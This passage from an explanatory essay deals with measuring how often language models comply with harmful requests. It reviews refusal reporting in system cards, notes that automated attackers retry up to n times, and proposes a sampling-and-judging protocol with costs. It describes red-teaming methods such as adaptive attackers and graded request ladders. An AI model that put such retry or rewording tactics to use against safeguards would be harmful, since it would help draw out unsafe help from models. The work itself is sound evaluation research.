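To estimate harm in deployment, a developer also has to weight each kind of request by how often users send it. Broadwater converts failure rates into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N E4B and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B, but these totals would hold only if every query were as risky as the test prompts, which came from a list of risk categories.

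### How system cards report refusals

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2026, their reporting varies in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow, for each category of difficult request. It also gives refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In a separate announcement, OpenAI summarised its cybersecurity tests with one refusal rate per model, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

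One of OpenAI's tests produces a curve close to the one that distinguishes the uniform model from the concentrated one. Automated attackers make up to n attempts, and OpenAI plots how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of them against n. But these attackers adapt to the model's answers, so the curve combines random variation with the attackers' skill. Sending each prompt n times unchanged would show the random variation alone, for comparison.

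OpenAI also states that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it deliberately chose difficult cases. A later revision of the card adds that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations separately. It summarises the results in words: the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. In its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.08% on harmless requests, plus or minus 0.09%. That range extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. An interval designed for rare events would avoid this problem.

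An average, even with a narrow interval around it, does not show whether the failures come from a few prompts or from all of them. A developer that already draws several samples per prompt could show this with a small table listing how many prompts had no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

### A protocol and its costs

A fuller evaluation could use 26,000 responses, all at the temperature and with the instructions that users will get:

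| Part | Design | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sample | 1,000 unrelated prompts, 5 separate samples each | 5,000 |
| Deep sample | 200 of those prompts, 50 new samples each | 10,000 |
| Graded requests | 10 ladders of 6 steps, 3 wordings per step, 50 samples each | 9,000 |
| Branched samples | 20 prompts with mixed results, 10 partial traces each, 10 branches per trace | 2,000 |

The broad sample gives the average and a first estimate of α and β. If the model complies 1% of the time with α = 0.1, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. For the deep sample, the tester should choose 100 prompts at random and 100 that gave mixed results. Only the random half represents the full set. When estimating rates for the mixed-result half, the tester must discard each prompt's original five samples, because choosing prompts for their mixed results biases those samples.

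The graded requests show whether refusals depend on harm or on wording, and the branches show how far the partial trace has already determined whether the model refuses. Outside testers may have to skip the branches if the provider hides the trace.

Two judges should label every response, and people should check some of the labels. Suppose the true compliance rate in the broad sample of 5,000 responses is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of compliances but mislabels 1% of refusals. It will label about 95 responses as compliances, but only 45 of those labels will be correct. Reading all 95 removes the false alarms. Finding the compliances that the judge missed is harder. Even if people check 300 randomly chosen responses labelled as refusals and find no errors, up to 1% of the remaining refusal labels could be wrong, which is as large as the rate the tester wants to measure. It is more efficient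 to read the responses on which the two judges disagree, along with a smaller random set.

Sampling can be cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts, including the judge, costs $0.06 with three samples per prompt and $0.95 with 50. At those prices, 26,000 responses would cost a little over $2. With a large reasoning model that used 3,000 tokens per response at $20 per million tokens, they would cost $1,560 before judging. Human time may be the larger expense, because two people who each spend two minutes on each of 400 responses need about 27 hours between them. Writing good ladders takes additional time.

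A developer that needs only the rate of harm has good reason to skip the ladders and branches in a routine release test. If users send a known mix of requests to a fixed model, a 1% compliance rate produces the same number of harmful answers whether it comes from errors or from a lenient state. The test still needs repeated samples, because the rate of harm also depends on how often users retry, and retries affect the uniform and concentrated models very differently.

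Explanations become useful when the developer plans to change the model, its instructions or its users, but the developer should still test them on new data. For the lock question, the developer could predict how the refusal rate will change once the request states who owns the lock. If the prediction is no more accurate than the old average refusal rate, the developer has not yet explained the model's refusals, even with the 11,000 responses collected for ladders and branches.
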